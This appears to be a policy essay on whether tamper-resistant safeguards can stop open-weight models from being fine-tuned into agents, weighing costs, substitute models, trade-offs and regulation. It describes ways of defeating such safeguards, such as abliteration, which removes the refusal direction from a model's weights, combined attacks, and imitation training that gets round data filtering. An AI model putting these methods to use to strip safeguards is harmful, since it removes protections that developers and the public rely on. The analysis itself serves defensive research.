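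Ji notes that state space models struggle to relate text to much earlier passages, but suggests they could become fast, efficient agents if they learned to keep long-term information in files. The one-action experiments make this more plausible, since those agents usually needed only a few thousand tokens at a time. Difficulty with distant text would also make the released model worse at ordinary work, such as answering questions about a long contract. Qwen 3.6 27B has three layers of a more efficient kind of attention for every full-attention layer, which can use the whole text. A developer using architecture as a safeguard would have to leave out the full-attention layers.

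## Whether a higher cost is worth having

Limits on a model's context and interface mostly delay casual users. Other safeguards may delay more capable people for longer, but nobody has shown that any of them lasts. People still disagree about whether a barrier is worth building if someone will eventually break it.

### What a delay can buy

Whether a higher price stops someone depends on their skills and resources. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), by Tse, Galeev and colleagues at Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, which makes the GLM open-weight models, distinguishes four groups. Ordinary users run what they can download and copy published tricks for getting round refusals. Skilled developers fine-tune with LoRA on a single machine. Professional teams can fine-tune whole models and build agents, and well-resourced actors have data and computing power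 comparable to the developer's. If a safeguard raised the price of agentic training from $10,000 to $1 million, it would stop nearly everyone in the first two groups and probably many professional teams.

One team can remove the safeguard and publish the result for everyone else, which weakens the case for a higher cost. Casper and colleagues note that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. If retraining an unprotected model costs each person $10,000, and a team spends $1 million retraining a protected one that 1,000 people then use, the average cost is only $1,000 per person. Retrained agents might spread more slowly than models trained to stop refusing requests, because someone who has spent $1 million on a good agent has a commercial reason to keep it private.

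Safeguards can also make a model less likely to become harmful by accident. In *TamperBench*, harmless fine-tuning left Llama-3-8B-Instruct with an average harmfulness score of 0.35, compared with 0.26 for a version protected by CRL, an extension of circuit breaking. Under malicious fine-tuning, both scored 0.85. This benefit has no obvious counterpart for agents, because agentic training that takes thousands of GPU-hours is deliberate.

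The other argument for delay is that it gives people time to prepare. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3 turned the security fixes in six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the updates, for about $1,000 per release. With a few months' warning, a browser maker could shorten the gap between publishing a fix and delivering it, but the delay does little good if nobody uses it to prepare.

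Delay also holds back defenders who rely on open models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the model-sharing site Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. An opponent quoted in the article replies that criminals can change tactics in a week, which is faster than hospitals can.

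### Whether safeguards add up

Supporters hope that several weak safeguards will combine into a strong one. Suppose that each of two safeguards, used alone, raises a $10,000 training bill to $50,000. If each independently multiplies the cost by five, the combined bill is $250,000. If each requires a separate $40,000 repair, the bill is $90,000. If a single repair removes both, the bill is $50,000, the same as with one safeguard.

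The most direct evidence comes from *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. Its stronger attack, abliteration, finds the direction in a model's activations associated with refusal and removes it from the weights. Combining TAR with ART, the paper's training against abliteration, defended against more kinds of attack than either did alone.

Combining ART with another safeguard did not give stronger protection against abliteration. On the Llama model, abliteration succeeded on 65 per cent of harmful requests with ART alone and 78 per cent with SEAM added. On a small Gemma model, it succeeded on 49 per cent with ART alone, 55 per cent with TAR added and 64 per cent with SEAM added. O'Brien and colleagues combined filtering with circuit breaking, but this defence failed when the attacker combined two methods of attack.

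To keep a model from being trained into an agent, a developer might combine filtered training data with a defence against reinforcement learning, but an attacker could get past both in one stage by training the model to imitate successful agent runs. This would supply the examples that filtering removed and produce the early successes that reinforcement learning needs. Combining filtering with a lock such as DLR-Lock would multiply the attacker's costs, because filtering makes the attacker train on more data and the lock makes that training more expensive. This would last only until the attacker removed the lock, which they would have to do only once.

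Casper and colleagues argue that imperfect methods can substantially improve risk management when "used in concert". The methods they list also include releasing a model in stages and tracing modified copies, which can still help after someone has broken the safeguards in the weights.

### When another model will do

All these multipliers assume that the attacker needs this particular model. Let C₀ be the cost of agentic training without the safeguard, M the safeguard's multiplier, and Cₛ the lowest cost of getting an equally good agent from some other model. The attacker pays

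min(M · C₀, Cₛ).

The table uses invented figures, with C₀ at $10,000 and M at 100.

| What else the attacker can download | Cheapest route | Price | Effective multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing comparable | Retrain the safeguarded model | $1,000,000 | 100 |
| A weaker model that needs five times as much training | Retrain the weaker model | $50,000 | 5 |
| An equally good chat model with no safeguard | Retrain that model | $10,000 | 1 |
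| An equally good model already trained as an agent | Download it | Almost nothing | Almost 0 |

Raising M to 1,000 would change only the first row.

Strong substitutes for a resistant model already exist. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) consider GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth in revenue. Z.AI advertised the earlier GLM-5.2 as "Built for Long-Horizon Tasks". In tests by Belcak and colleagues, MiniMax M2.7, Step 3.7 Flash and Qwen 3.6 27B each resolved between 68 and 73 per cent of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. If a developer published a chat model no better than these and made it resistant to agentic training, anyone who wanted an agent could use one of them instead.

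A safeguard could matter more on a model that is ahead of every open alternative. The lag between closed and open models roughly indicates how long that lead would last. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap on its index of combined benchmark results was eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. On cyber tasks, Epoch put the lag at six to seven months in October.

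Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months in its earlier tests. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. On longer exercises in simulated networks, it matched Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Open-weight substitutes therefore seem weakest on long tasks, where agent skill matters most. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

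The overall figure of four months may be too low. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones, although poor hosting of open models may have exaggerated the private gap. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to using any single figure because it hides which capabilities the open models have.

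If a leading company published its best model with a perfect safeguard, it might keep agents of that quality out of general reach for about four to eight months. After that, the safeguard would protect little unless other developers adopted it too. Even a shared safeguard could hold back only agents better than those already published, because nobody could recall those. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that the shrinking gap leaves defenders less time to prepare. A few extra months would therefore be worth more than before, but they are also becoming harder to get.

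### What the developer gives up

A safeguard can make a model worse at ordinary work. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* measured how often protected Llama models refused harmless instructions. The table gives these refusal rates as percentages.

| Model size | No added safeguard | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 0.5 | 2.1 | 5.4 |
| 3 billion weights | 0.4 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
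| 8 billion weights | 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

At the largest model size, TAR would raise wrongful refusals from about 1,000 to 24,000 per million requests. That may be tolerable, but TAR also lowered the same model's score on general-knowledge questions by about 20 points. ART raised wrongful refusals from zero to 11 per cent on a Gemma model with no other protection, but lowered them from 13.5 to 5 per cent on one that already had TAR.

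Some defences do far more damage. In *TamperBench*, CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the general-knowledge scores of two Llama models from 38–46 per cent to 7–9 per cent, about what guessing would score on a test with up to ten options per question. After being attacked, the models still had average harmfulness scores of at least 0.70. These tests used each method's default settings. Tuning can reduce the loss, as it did for Booster on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where the loss fell from 14 points to eight.

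Data filtering has a better record. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes models trained without viral proteins. Those with 35 million to three billion weights were worse at predicting viral proteins but no worse at predicting others. However, agent runs are harder to filter out than viral proteins, which a developer can identify by their source, because agent runs overlap with the ordinary coding data that a chat model needs.

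The developer also has to pay for the defence. By the earlier estimate, simulating agentic reinforcement learning could take tens of thousands of GPU-hours, even if the developer reused each attack many times. A lock on all training would rule out legitimate fine-tuning, such as adapting the model to a neglected language, which Tse and colleagues list among the main benefits of open release.

For most open-weight developers, the biggest drawback of the safeguard is probably commercial. Agent skills are a large part of what users now want, and a chat-only model would have to compete with free models that can also act as agents. A company that sells access to its own agent has a different incentive, because it could release a chat model to attract users and rely on the safeguard to stop rivals from turning that model into a competing product. But it would gain little while rivals can build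 on GLM or Kimi instead.

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that private developers currently have limited incentives to work on robust safeguards. Researchers face a similar problem, since they may put much effort into a method that someone else soon breaks.

### What a developer can honestly claim

A developer cannot support the claim that nobody can turn its model into an agent. Even a narrower claim, such as "the model resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning", can mislead, because resistance to one kind of training may depend on how the developer wrote the weights. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) revisits O'Brien and colleagues' biology filter and reports that rewriting the unfiltered model's weights reproduced the filtered model's apparent resistance with little effort. It concludes that filtering may add little or no tamper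 resistance once we account for differences in how the weights are written.

This makes slow relearning poor evidence of missing knowledge, though it does not show that the filtered model knew the biology. The same paper notes that a model trained without a dataset can still learn transferable knowledge from other data, which is a concern for agent skills. A developer could accurately say that it left agent runs out of training and still have no basis for estimating how much retraining would cost.

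A more defensible claim would include the cheapest successful attack independent testers found, the agent performance that attack reached, and the cost of reaching the same performance without the safeguard. It would also include the methods the testers tried and how much they spent looking for better ones. Tse and colleagues want developers to report wider uncertainty about the remaining risk for open-weight models than for models they host themselves.

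Casper and colleagues propose testing models against much more than fine-tuning, including pruning weights, merging models, reducing numerical precision, distillation and changing activations. They point out that results are hard to compare because researchers variously measure attacks in tokens, steps, compute or effort, and that the lack of common tests may encourage developers to add superficial safeguards that happen to score well. They also want to know which combinations of attacks need testing, since testing all of them would take too much compute. Some developers' licence terms and technical restrictions currently hinder outside safety testing.

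Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025 and found few claims that could be tested. Six of the ten mentioned curating data for safety, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing the model under tampering. Developers may have used methods they didn't mention. Casper and colleagues suggest that cryptographic proofs of training could eventually let a developer prove that it filtered out certain data, but these proofs require far too much computation for today's large models.

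### Rules that give credit for durability

Tse and colleagues come closest to giving developers explicit credit for tamper resistance. Their voluntary framework sorts models into green, yellow and red zones by the risk that remains after safeguards. A model qualifies for unrestricted release only if the risk is broadly acceptable both for the released version and for versions others might make from it. A safeguard that survives retraining could therefore move a model from yellow, where the framework recommends staged or restricted access, to green. Tse and colleagues also recommend a new assessment whenever a developer materially changes a model's tool use or agent capabilities.

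The framework also includes marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already do with existing models. This accounts for the fact that people could use another model instead, but it also weakens the incentive to build safeguards. If strong open agents are already available, a developer can argue that another one adds little risk. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases from successive releases can add up.

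Casper and colleagues found none of their five kinds of safeguard in the documentation for Z.AI's 2025 model, GLM-4.5. The company changed its practice for GLM-5.3, released in 2026. It gave vetted security partners access first, then opened the model more widely through its own servers, and published the weights last. The staged release gave outsiders time to test the model but did not make the published weights harder to retrain.

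Government rules mostly address durability indirectly. According to Tse and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations, adversarial testing, incident reporting and cybersecurity for open models that pose systemic risk. Someone who changes such a model enough can become its legal provider. A Chinese framework from the standards committee TC260 asks developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, warn users about risks and specify prohibited uses. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary review of frontier models for cyber risk so far does not cover open ones.

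A precise requirement would be hard to write today. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) described methods for reducing the risks of open-weight models as immature. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) urges developers to invest in safeguards that fit emerging risk standards, but calls the methods early-stage. If a regulator credited a safeguard based on the developer's own tests, it could reward the kind of result that outside researchers have repeatedly overturned.

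### A measurement that could settle the dispute

Both sides could agree to measure the cost multiplier on a model with no close substitute. They would first choose a level of agent performance, including on long tasks in unfamiliar scaffolds, that nobody could reach by retraining another open-weight model. The developer would then provide two versions of its model that differed only in the safeguard. Vetted testers could attack both versions during a staged release, before anyone else had the weights.

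The attackers would have to be independent of the developer and free to adapt. They could rewrite the weights, mix in ordinary data, train the model to imitate runs from other agents, and then use reinforcement learning. They would need the same budget for each version to find the best method of attacking it. A second round would show how much of the cost multiplier remained when attackers could use any model they liked.

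If several capable teams could not get the multiplier below ten, the developer would have good evidence that the safeguard kept agents of that quality from people with small budgets. With a multiplier near two, the upper end of the earlier estimate for restoring missing agent data during imitation training, a safeguard that also damaged the model or blocked useful fine-tuning would be much harder to justify. Testers would have to repeat the measurement as training methods improved, because a new method could make only the safeguarded version cheaper to retrain.
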